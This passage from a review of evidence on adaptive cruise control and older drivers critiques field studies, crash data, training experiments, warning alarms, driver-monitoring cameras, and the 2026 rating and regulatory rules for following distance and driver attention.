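| Strong braking events per 100 km | 3.5 | 1.6 | 0.56 |
| Hardest braking in a trip | 0.30 g | 0.32 g | 0.19 |
| Strong sideways events per 100 km | 16.9 | 8.0 | 0.12 |
| Highest sideways acceleration in a trip | 0.46 g | 0.46 g | 0.93 |

The clearest result, the drop in strong accelerations, has little to do with rear-end crashes and may not be due to ACC. Drivers accelerate hard when pulling out of junctions and joining fast roads, which they do less often per kilometre on a trip that is mostly motorway. Liang and colleagues had too few ACC trips to adjust for road type or traffic. They also point out that older people are not known for aggressive acceleration, so the benefit may not matter much in practice.

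The braking results are more relevant but inconclusive. With ACC on, the hardest braking was slightly harder, which could easily be chance, and strong braking was less frequent, which could also be chance. The p-values are probably too low, because the researchers treated each trip as independent. If three or four keen users made most of the 34 trips, the results reflect how those people drive more than the effect of ACC.

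Their report also states that drivers had poorer lateral control with ACC on, and recommends combining ACC with lane keeping assistance for that reason. The table doesn't support the claim of poorer control. The same 18 people had about half as many strong sideways events per kilometre on ACC trips as on trips without it, though the difference was not significant.

Strong sideways events were more common with ACC only when the Virginia drivers were compared with a different group of people. These were 30 drivers aged 70 to 79 in State College, Pennsylvania, who had taken part in an earlier national study using their own cars, which did not have these systems. They averaged 6.4 events per 100 km on trips of more than ten minutes, compared with 8.0 on the Virginia drivers' ACC trips, a statistically significant difference.

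This comparison is weak. The researchers chose State College because it is a university town like Blacksburg, where the Virginia drivers lived, but the roads, traffic and cars were different. The Virginia cars were newer, more expensive and unfamiliar to their drivers. Overall, the Virginia drivers accelerated hard 5.5 times as often per kilometre as the Pennsylvania drivers. Driver assistance is unlikely to have caused that, and more powerful engines are a more likely explanation. Differences in brakes, steering or bends could similarly have affected the other measures.

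The same problem affects a result that favours ACC. The Pennsylvania drivers braked hard 8.2 times per 100 km, and the Virginia drivers only 1.6 times on ACC trips. But on trips without ACC, the Virginia drivers still braked hard only 3.5 times per 100 km, so about 70% of the difference was there even without it.

Liang and colleagues found no significant change in how much people drove, or in how often they drove at night, in rush hour or on fast roads. But participants drove a borrowed car for only six weeks, which is too short to show whether ACC leads older people to drive more. If it does, a lower crash rate per mile might not mean fewer crashes.

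### A second analysis of the same drives

Liang's dissertation uses a different comparison group of 28 drivers from three towns, restricted to cars from model years 2010 to 2012. Drivers of the equipped cars had 66% fewer strong braking events per kilometre (rate ratio 0.34, interval 0.16 to 0.74). In the raw counts, the difference was only 39%, with 4.2 events per 100 km in the equipped cars and 6.8 in the others. The 66% figure comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between drivers, so a few people who drove a lot and often braked hard have less influence on it. Both figures cover the whole set of systems, whether or not the driver was using ACC.

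To isolate the effect of ACC, Liang compared 45 stretches of driving with ACC on and lane keeping off against 28 stretches with both off, and found no significant differences. Each stretch lasted at least a minute, with speed never below 60 km/h. The published results for ACC cover six measures of sideways movement, with p-values from 0.11 to 0.77, so they add no support to the claim of poorer lateral control. With so few stretches, though, the analysis could have missed a real effect.

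Hard braking became less frequent over the six weeks. Between days 26 and 30, drivers braked hard 28% less often per kilometre than in the first five days, while strong sideways events rose by 35%. These changes could reflect growing confidence or where people drove. The largest drop in hard braking, 61%, came between days 16 and 20, when the group drove about 5,000 km, compared with 3,400 km in the first five days. They made slightly fewer trips, so the trips were longer on average and probably included more motorway driving.

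It is also unclear how well braking at 0.3 g indicates danger. In the national study's data on older drivers, Liang found that braking at 0.6 g or more was the best indicator of crashes and near-crashes. The 18 Virginia drivers never braked that hard, so the analysis needed a lower threshold. Liang found that braking at 0.3 g also predicts crashes and near-crashes, but warned that lower thresholds include a lot of ordinary driving.

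The choice of braking threshold can change the result, as two earlier studies of older drivers with poor contrast sensitivity (difficulty telling objects from their background) show. These drivers braked above 0.35 g less often than others in one study, but above 0.75 g more often in the other. Liang's explanation is that drivers with poorer sight are generally more cautious but have to make emergency stops more often. A fall in moderate braking with ACC could therefore mean that driving became safer or only gentler.

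### Speed and attention

Antin and colleagues used data from 14 of the same 18 people, so their study is not independent evidence. They compared these drivers with 82 people aged 25 to 54 who commuted around Washington, D.C. in similar cars. Everyone was new to partial driving automation.

Across both groups, drivers drove 4.4 mph faster relative to the speed limit with the automation on than when it was available but off. The researchers matched each stretch of driving with automation to one without it by driver, time of day and type of day, and included only speeds above 40 mph. The older drivers also exceeded the limit more often with the automation on.

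If older drivers speed up by that much, they lose the advantage of driving slowly. In the stopping example above, another 4.4 mph would increase the older driver's stopping distance from 101 to 112 m, which is longer than the younger driver's 109 m. But the 4.4 mph is an average for both groups, and most of the data came from the middle-aged drivers. Antin and colleagues acknowledge that people may have switched the automation on when the road was clear enough to go faster anyway. They had too few stretches with ACC alone to measure its effect separately.

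By contrast, a simulator study by Guo, Blythe and others, which Liang cites, found that ACC improved speed control among drivers over 60 on open roads, in built-up areas and where speed limits were low. One reason for the difference may be that a set speed helps people who drift over the limit by accident but not those who choose a speed above it.

The results on attention are more reassuring, because the older drivers looked away from the road less often and for less time than the middle-aged ones, whether the automation was on or off. They were also less likely to do something else while driving with it on. However, the two groups did high-risk tasks equally often. A driver who is looking at the road can also miss a hazard or fail to recognise that ACC isn't responding to it.

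None of the older drivers used partial automation for more than three hours in six weeks, so they were still learning to use it during the study. They also used ACC at some point in only 252 of their 1,983 trips (13%). The older people in the field test and owner surveys used it far more. The survey respondents had ACC on their own cars, and many may have wanted it, whereas the Virginia drivers got it with a borrowed car and made mostly short trips.

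### Taking back control

*The influence of age on the take-over of vehicle control in highly automated driving* (Körber et al., 2016) compared 36 people aged 60 or over with 36 aged 28 or under in a simulator, using automation more advanced than adaptive cruise control. The car drove itself until the driver was prompted to take over. The older drivers responded as quickly as the younger ones, but braked more often and harder, and kept a longer time to collision.

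In a 2022 study by Peng and others, which Liang cites, drivers under 35 steered more steadily after a takeover request than drivers over 65. The two results are compatible because an older driver can respond quickly and still have more trouble controlling the car.

These experiments are only loosely relevant to ACC. The car had been doing all the driving, so the driver had to get back into position and work out what was happening, which should make the task harder than with ACC. But the car also signalled when to act. In the most dangerous ACC failures, such as when the system doesn't detect a stopped vehicle, the car gives no signal, so the driver has to notice that it is not slowing down. Körber's results suggest that many older people can brake promptly when alerted, but don't show how soon they would notice the problem on their own.

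Many of the Virginia participants described themselves as nervous, confused or anxious about the technology at the start and as positive or confident at the end, according to Safe-D, the university research centre that funded the study. They also reported more confidence in the features that accelerate and brake. This may or may not help them, because confidence makes people more likely to use ACC, but the ratings don't measure whether the participants also learned when not to rely on it.

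### How older owners learn to use it

Many older drivers teach themselves to use adaptive cruise control (ACC). The AAA Foundation's *Older Drivers and Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2020) summarises results from LongROAD, a US study that follows 2,990 drivers aged 65 to 79 when they joined. Inspections and the drivers' own reports suggest that only about 5 to 7% of their cars had ACC. That figure is out of date because ACC has since become much more common in new cars.

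Participants generally knew which systems their cars had but were less likely to know how to use them. The figures below are averages across all the technologies the study covered, including parking aids and navigation.

| How they learned to use the technology | Share |
|---|---|
| Worked it out themselves | 48.9% |
| From the dealer | 19.8% |
| Never learned | 13.2% |
| From the owner's manual | 11.8% |
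| From family or friends | 3.9% |

Trial and error is a poor way to learn the limits of ACC, though it is adequate for a parking camera, where mistakes are usually obvious and harmless. An owner can use ACC for years without meeting a stopped queue that it fails to detect, and each uneventful trip makes it seem more capable than it is. Women were more likely than men to say they had never learned to use ACC, and less likely to have read the manual or worked it out themselves. Drivers who never learned to use it may leave it off, in which case it neither helps nor harms them.

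LongROAD's participants were healthier, wealthier and better educated than older Americans in general. The Virginia volunteers also seem to have been healthy and active. Neither study therefore provides much evidence about drivers with poor sight, slower thinking or stiff joints, the people driver assistance is most often supposed to help.

### Crash data by age

The most closely related large-scale evidence is on AEB. PARTS estimated that AEB prevents about half of rear-end crashes overall, but the reduction was smaller for older drivers than for younger ones. It found no clear difference by driver age for crashes with a moderate or worse injury, or for fatal and serious crashes, though there were too few fatal and serious crashes to rule out a difference.

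AEB also appeared less effective at preventing injury crashes when someone over 65 was in the car. PARTS suggests that other differences, such as who was driving, may explain this. Frailty is another possible reason. Even after AEB slows the car, an impact that wouldn't injure a 40-year-old could injure an 80-year-old, and the crash would still count as an injury crash.

PARTS did not study ACC, so these results don't show that ACC works less well for older drivers. If AEB prevents fewer of their rear-end crashes, there may even be more left for ACC to prevent. For example, if AEB prevented a hypothetical 40% of these crashes instead of 49%, about 18% more would remain. But whatever makes AEB less effective for older drivers might affect ACC too.

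None of the crash or insurance studies described here estimates ACC's effect on older drivers separately. Cicchino's study of Nissan Rogues adjusted for age, but the Rogues with ACC and no steering support had only 107 relevant motorway crashes among drivers of all ages. People over 65 make up about 18% of licensed US drivers, so even if they crashed in proportion to their numbers, they would account for only about 19 of those crashes. By the earlier calculation, a study needs about 1,400 crashes in cars with ACC to have a good chance of detecting a 10% reduction. Getting that many from older drivers would take nearly 8,000 crashes among drivers of all ages.

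### Does it compensate for ageing?

ACC is most likely to help older drivers when the car is following a vehicle it has detected. It picks up small changes in closing speed that a driver with poorer sight might miss, and starts slowing the car without any action from the driver. In the worked example, the break-even delay at a 1.5-second gap is 1.4 seconds, about eight times the 0.17 seconds by which older drivers' reactions were slower. ACC may also make long journeys less tiring. Because older people are more easily hurt, they also benefit more than younger people when ACC reduces the speed of a crash without preventing it.

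ACC may not help older drivers because supervising it takes divided attention and quick reactions, which ageing tends to weaken. Liang cites research in which older adults did worse than younger ones when they had to respond to several alerts while driving. Poor contrast sensitivity is a particular concern because a stopped vehicle in the dark is hard for both ACC and an older driver to detect.

Older drivers' habits may offset some of this. They tend to choose long gaps, and the older Virginia drivers looked away from the road less than the middle-aged ones. Whether these habits are enough depends mainly on how older drivers react when ACC fails to detect a stopped vehicle, which none of the experiments described here tested in anyone over 65.

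ACC probably helps a healthy older driver who uses the longest gap setting in ordinary motorway traffic, drives at the same speed as before and knows that ACC may not stop for a queue. The benefit is likely to be small for someone who already leaves a long gap and rarely uses motorways. ACC is a poor reason for a driver who has begun to miss hazards to keep driving on fast roads, because the driver still has to notice the hazards that ACC misses.

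## What keeps drivers ready to brake?

The remedy with the best evidence is an alarm that sounds when ACC can't brake hard enough. It works only if ACC has detected the vehicle ahead and the gap leaves the driver time to react. Training improves drivers' knowledge of ACC's limits, though the main recent experiment did not test whether it makes them brake sooner. Safety ratings rely heavily on cameras that watch the driver, but none of the studies described here measured how many rear-end crashes the cameras prevent.

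### What owners believe

In the Californian survey by Jenness and colleagues, 72% of owners were unaware of any manufacturer's warnings about their system. Besides the 43% who expected it to help them avoid a stopped vehicle, 27% expected it to prevent a collision when following another car on a curvy road, and 24% expected the same in stop-and-go traffic. The systems of the time would probably not have done so.

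Owners were more cautious in practice, since 85% said they avoided ACC in stop-and-go traffic and 61% said they avoided it on curvy roads. Choosing when to use ACC doesn't help with a stopped queue on a motorway, because drivers don't know about the queue when they switch ACC on.

Aldugom and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Llaneras in which 99% of ACC users did not know that the system fails to recognise stationary vehicles. That figure is much higher than 43%, probably because the questions differed. A driver who has never thought about stopped vehicles doesn't know about the limit, but doesn't necessarily expect the car to brake for them.

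Both surveys are nearly 20 years old, and the right answer now depends on the car and its speed. But people still don't seem to learn much about ACC by owning it. In a 2021 study by DeGuzman and Donmez, cited in the same review, owners overestimated the system and did not necessarily know more than non-owners.

Drivers used to ACC can also expect too much of a car without it. In the Californian survey, 12 of 327 owners (3.7%) reported a collision or close call in a car with ordinary cruise control because they had expected it to slow down by itself. Only 2 reported hitting something with ACC on.

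Several experiments suggest that drivers who know ACC's limits respond sooner. Aldugom and colleagues describe research by Gaspar's group in which drivers who understood ACC better reacted faster when it failed to detect something, such as a slow motorcycle. The others seemed to react more slowly because they were unsure what the system would do. In older experiments, drivers who had not heard that ACC could fail took longer to respond or were more likely to crash.

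This is the best evidence that knowledge affects braking, but the review reports no reaction times to compare with the break-even delay. People who have just learned about a failure are also likely to expect one during the experiment.

### Half an hour of training

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of teaching the limits of ACC and lane keeping assistance to 36 middle-aged and older people who had never used either. They randomly split the participants into three groups of 12. One group read owner's manuals, one studied a short illustrated guide on a tablet, and one practised in a driving simulator. The simulator group faced eight situations that the systems may not handle, four of which involved ACC. Each group trained for 30 minutes.

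Everyone took a quiz before the training, right after it, and within a week, once they had driven a car with both systems on real roads. The drive lasted 37 minutes on average and was mostly on highways, with an experimenter on board to answer questions. The table shows, in order, the three scores the researchers estimated for a middle-aged woman using a statistical model.

| Training | Multiple-choice questions | True/false questions |
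|---|---|---|
| Owner's manual | 17%, 66%, 63% | 64%, 92%, 89% |
| Illustrated guide | 16%, 83%, 76% | 68%, 86%, 89% |
| Simulator practice | 24%, 64%, 66% | 64%, 75%, 81% |

All three groups learned a lot and retained most of it until the drive. The guide group scored highest on the multiple-choice questions, but its advantage over the manual group was statistically significant only right after training (p = 0.048). On the true/false questions, the manual group did at least as well. The claim that the guide teaches best therefore depends on one barely significant result. Older participants scored slightly lower than middle-aged ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

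Every group received training, and everyone answered the questionnaire three times, so some of the improvement may come from practice with the questions. The questionnaire also covered lane keeping, so the scores don't show how many people learned that ACC may not stop for a stationary car.

On the road, people who had studied the guide switched ACC on 1.45 times as often as those who had read the manual, or about 11 times instead of 8. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as better-informed and safer use, but they did not measure following distance, glances or braking in an emergency. ACC must go off before a driver can switch it on again, so a high count might mean that drivers often took over, which would be reassuring, or just that they were trying out the buttons.

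The guide group may not have used ACC for longer in total. Activations grew longer as the drive went on only in the manual group. Half an hour into the drive, the modelled length of a typical activation was about 200 seconds in the manual group and 80 in the guide group. (The paper doesn't state the unit, but seconds fit the length of the drive.) Even if the guide had increased total use, that alone would not make driving safer, because more use also means more time in which the driver has to notice what ACC misses.

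Older drivers kept ACC on about 45 seconds longer each time than middle-aged drivers. They also switched it on about 19% less often, though that difference was not statistically significant. Judging by these two estimates, both age groups had it on for about the same total time. The longer stretches could mean that older drivers relied on ACC more or interrupted it less, but the experiment doesn't show which.

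### Why one lesson may not be enough

Zhang and colleagues cite a long-term road study by Beggiato and colleagues (2015), *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, in which drivers trusted the system more as they used it but tended to forget limits they had not experienced. Drivers could easily forget the system's limits with stopped queues in the same way. Zhang and colleagues gave their last quiz within a week of the training, too soon to show this kind of forgetting.

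The emphasis of the training also matters. In *Driver expectations of a partial driving automation system in relation to branding and training*, Singer and colleagues (2024) found that training focused on what the system could do made people overconfident, even though the information was accurate. A dealer who spends the handover demonstrating how smoothly the car follows traffic could have the same effect.

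Dealers also have little time to train buyers. The whole handover of a new car takes about 30 minutes, according to a 2015 J.D. Power report cited by Zhang and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues' training alone takes that long. They also cite a 2019 study in which Noble's group compared manuals with multimedia training and found limited gains in knowledge and virtually no change in how people drove.

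Short reminders, particularly about stopped vehicles, would make more sense than a single lesson, but none of these studies tested them. Another option is to let drivers experience a failure safely. In a 2023 study by Pradhan's group, cited by Aldugom and colleagues, drivers who experienced both routine and rare failures understood ACC better and adjusted their trust. Zhang's simulator practice was based on the same idea, but drivers who did it scored no better on the quiz than those who read the manual.

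### A longer gap and a clear alarm

A longer default gap would help even drivers who have forgotten what they were told, because people rarely change the setting. In the earlier worked example, lengthening the gap from 1.0 to 1.5 seconds gives the driver 1.2 more seconds to brake if ACC responds and 0.5 more seconds if it doesn't.

The best evidence on the effect of the gap itself comes from FHWA's follow-up experiment, in which fewer drivers crashed with a 1.1-second gap than with a 0.6-second gap. That experiment compared fixed gaps, and none of the studies described here tested whether a longer default gap leads to fewer crashes on real roads. Some drivers would probably shorten the default if other cars kept cutting in.

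An alarm that sounds when ACC reaches its braking limit is meant for drivers who wait to see whether ACC will brake hard enough. The controller already calculates the braking required, so it can trigger the alarm as soon as that exceeds the maximum it is allowed to apply. In the worked example, with the simple control law and invented gains used earlier, this happens about 0.8 seconds after the lead car starts to brake.

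| Time gap | Latest moment to brake | Time left after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 2.1 s | 1.3 s |
| 1.5 s | 3.3 s | 2.5 s |
| 2.0 s | 4.6 s | 3.8 s |

A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react to the alarm would be too late at the shortest gap but would have a second to spare at the 1.5-second gap. The alarm and the longer gap therefore work best together.

The strongest support for such an alarm comes from FHWA's four-group experiment, in which stronger automatic braking reduced crashes only when an alarm came with it. Aldugom and colleagues report that alerts combining sound, light and vibration work well, and that a continuous display of what the system is doing helps drivers judge when to intervene. Experienced users may need the alarm less, since most of those in Moeckli and colleagues' study took over before it sounded.

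The alarm's one serious gap is that it doesn't sound when ACC hasn't detected a stopped vehicle, because the controller then doesn't calculate any need to brake.

### Keeping emergency braking on

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) can act when the driver brakes too late, but only if it is on. Mueller's overview for IIHS, *Advanced driver assistance*, cites a check of more than 2,000 vehicles arriving at dealerships in 2023. AEB was on in 93% of them. IIHS's test protocol, *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024), penalises cars that let the driver use partial driving automation with AEB off.

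The possible gain from keeping AEB on is modest. The PARTS estimate that AEB cuts rear-end crashes by 49% covers all equipped cars, including any in which the driver had turned it off. If AEB was off in 7% of them, it prevented about 53% of rear-end crashes when it was on. Turning it on in those cars would prevent about 7% of the rear-end crashes that equipped cars still have, assuming their drivers are otherwise typical. The IIHS requirement would achieve only part of this, because it applies only while the automation is in use.

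### Watching the driver

A driver-monitoring camera addresses inattention directly by triggering a warning when the driver looks away for too long. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) awards points to cars that detect a single glance away from the road lasting 3 to 4 seconds, or repeated glances totalling 10 seconds within a 30-second period. In Shen's automated group, the average glance at the screen lasted just over 5 seconds, which would trigger a warning.

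A driver-monitoring warning often comes too late to help in the emergency itself. If a driver using ACC at a gap of 1.5 seconds looks away just as the lead car brakes hard, a warning after 3 seconds leaves only 0.3 seconds to start braking in time. At a gap of 2 seconds, it leaves 1.6 seconds, just enough for a typical reaction. Monitoring is more likely to help by discouraging long glances away from the road throughout the journey, so that fewer drivers are looking away when an emergency occurs.

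Euro NCAP also awards points if forward collision warning (FCW) or AEB acts at least 0.2 seconds earlier for a distracted driver. The car has to switch to this more sensitive mode within a second of the driver looking away. A car travelling at 30 m/s covers 6 m in 0.2 seconds, and braking that much sooner at 7 m/s² would prevent a 33 km/h impact with a stationary car. The earlier response makes up for about a third of the 0.58-second delay that Shen measured in drivers using automation. This benefit is calculated, not measured from crashes, and assumes that the sensors detect the obstacle.

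The two fatal Mach-E crashes show how monitoring can fail. The San Antonio driver did not keep watching the road despite two warnings, and the Philadelphia driver apparently held a phone in her line of sight. Euro NCAP's harder phone tests include a phone held up in front of the windscreen but exclude the central part of the driver's view, so a car could pass them without detecting a phone held there. These two crashes do not show how often the same cameras have made a driver look up in time.

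A camera also can't detect whether a driver who is watching the road intends to brake. Mueller cites two studies in which people who trusted the automation too much failed to intervene even when they saw the hazard. For those drivers, knowing that ACC may not stop the car matters more than where they are looking.

### Keeping the distance after the driver brakes

*Adaptive Distance Control*, by Lich, Schlender and colleagues, describes a system the supplier Bosch is developing that, unlike ordinary ACC, stays active when the driver brakes. The driver uses the accelerator as usual while the system maintains a minimum gap, on any road. The driver can choose an initial gap of 1.0 to 2.5 seconds and temporarily shorten it by pressing the pedal further. Pressing it very hard overrides the system.

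This design could reduce late braking because the driver's foot stays on the accelerator and the system would be on far more of the time than ACC. But it brakes no harder than ACC, so the driver or AEB still has to handle emergencies. Drivers might also come to rely on it to slow the car, a possibility the researchers did not test.

Lich and colleagues measured close following in drone recordings of six German motorways. Of 89,139 cars, 8.9% followed within 0.6 seconds of the vehicle ahead for more than a second while staying in their lane. About a quarter were closer than 1.0 second at some point. A system with a minimum setting of 0.6 seconds would therefore leave most of this close following unchanged.

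By one calculation from German crash data, the system could influence up to 5.3% of all crashes with casualties, or about 16,100 a year if every car had it. The figure covers rear-end crashes in which AEB works less well, such as those on slippery roads, at closing speeds above 60 km/h, or where the cars overlap by less than half their width.

That figure is an upper limit on the system's effect, because it includes crashes that the system might only make milder. Slippery roads also lengthen the system's braking distance. The researchers worked for Bosch, which had an interest in a high estimate. A system that maintains a following gap is least likely to help when the vehicle hit was stationary throughout, and the share of such cases among the rear-end crashes they considered ranged from 8% on motorways to 44% in towns.

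### What ratings and rules required in 2026

In 2026 the main rating programmes assessed drivers' attention far more than the following gap they use. Neither IIHS nor Euro NCAP gave points for a longer default gap.

| | IIHS | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| ACC gap setting in the tests | Longest | Closest |
| Warning to an inattentive driver | Two kinds of alert within 10 seconds, for a good rating | After a look away of 3 to 4 seconds |
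| Continued inattention | Car starts an emergency slowdown within 35 seconds | Bonus points for locking the driver out after three distractions in 30 minutes |
| Moving off after a stop | Only if the driver is looking ahead or has stopped for less than 10 seconds | Full points only if the driver is looking at the road |

The IIHS ratings cover only partial driving automation, not ACC on its own. IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* rates 14 systems on cars up to model year 2024, one as acceptable, two as marginal and eleven as poor. None met all the driver-monitoring requirements, according to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*. Mercedes-Benz's system had no driver camera, and BMW's did not react when testers covered the lens.

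An overall rating can be a poor guide to how well a system keeps drivers attentive. Ford's BlueCruise rated good for attention reminders and acceptable for monitoring, but poor overall. In the institute's scoring table, 50 of BlueCruise's 73 penalty points came from the category that covers seat belts, AEB and lane departure systems. With a good score in that category, it would have rated acceptable overall.

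The ACC tests in Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) are more relevant to following distance. The test car approaches a stationary car at 60 to 130 km/h, and only braking of up to about 5 m/s² counts, so automatic emergency braking (AEB) can't earn the points. The tests use the closest following setting, which gives manufacturers some reason to lengthen their shortest gap, but not to change the default.

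At 130 km/h, a car that brakes at 3.5 m/s² after a one-second delay needs about 222 m to stop, so stopping for a stationary car from that speed is a demanding test. But tests with a stationary car, on straight and curved roads, account for only 2 of the 15 points for ACC, so a car can fail them at the highest speeds and still score well overall.

Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) describes a separate grade that discourages manufacturers from adding assistance without keeping the driver involved. A car that scores 90 for assistance but 60 for driver engagement gets only 60 for the two together. Manufacturers may delay the distraction warning while ACC and steering support are both on, for instance from 3 to 4.5 seconds, if they keep the normal timing in at least some critical situations. In the 1.5-second example, a warning at 4.5 seconds would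 come half a second before impact.

The same grade awards up to 5 points out of 100 for a quick guide to the system and its limits, and 10 for a name that includes a word such as "assist". Given what Singer's group found, what the guide emphasizes probably matters as much as whether there is one.

These programmes are voluntary, but UN rules bind manufacturers in countries that apply them. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since September 2024, sets approval rules for driver control assistance systems, its term for partial driving automation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), a proposed revision would add "safe headway assistance", stronger monitoring of driver disengagement and regular reporting of safety-critical events. A UN working party adopted the draft in January 2026 and sent it for a vote in June.

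At the January meeting, China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's representative raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group replied that each revision added new uses and did not aim to correct safety problems. The working party's chair said it would welcome safety data from any country.

The U.S. federal AEB standard is due to take effect in September 2029, but Mueller reports that NHTSA now wants to extend the deadline to 2031. The standard sets no following distance for ACC.
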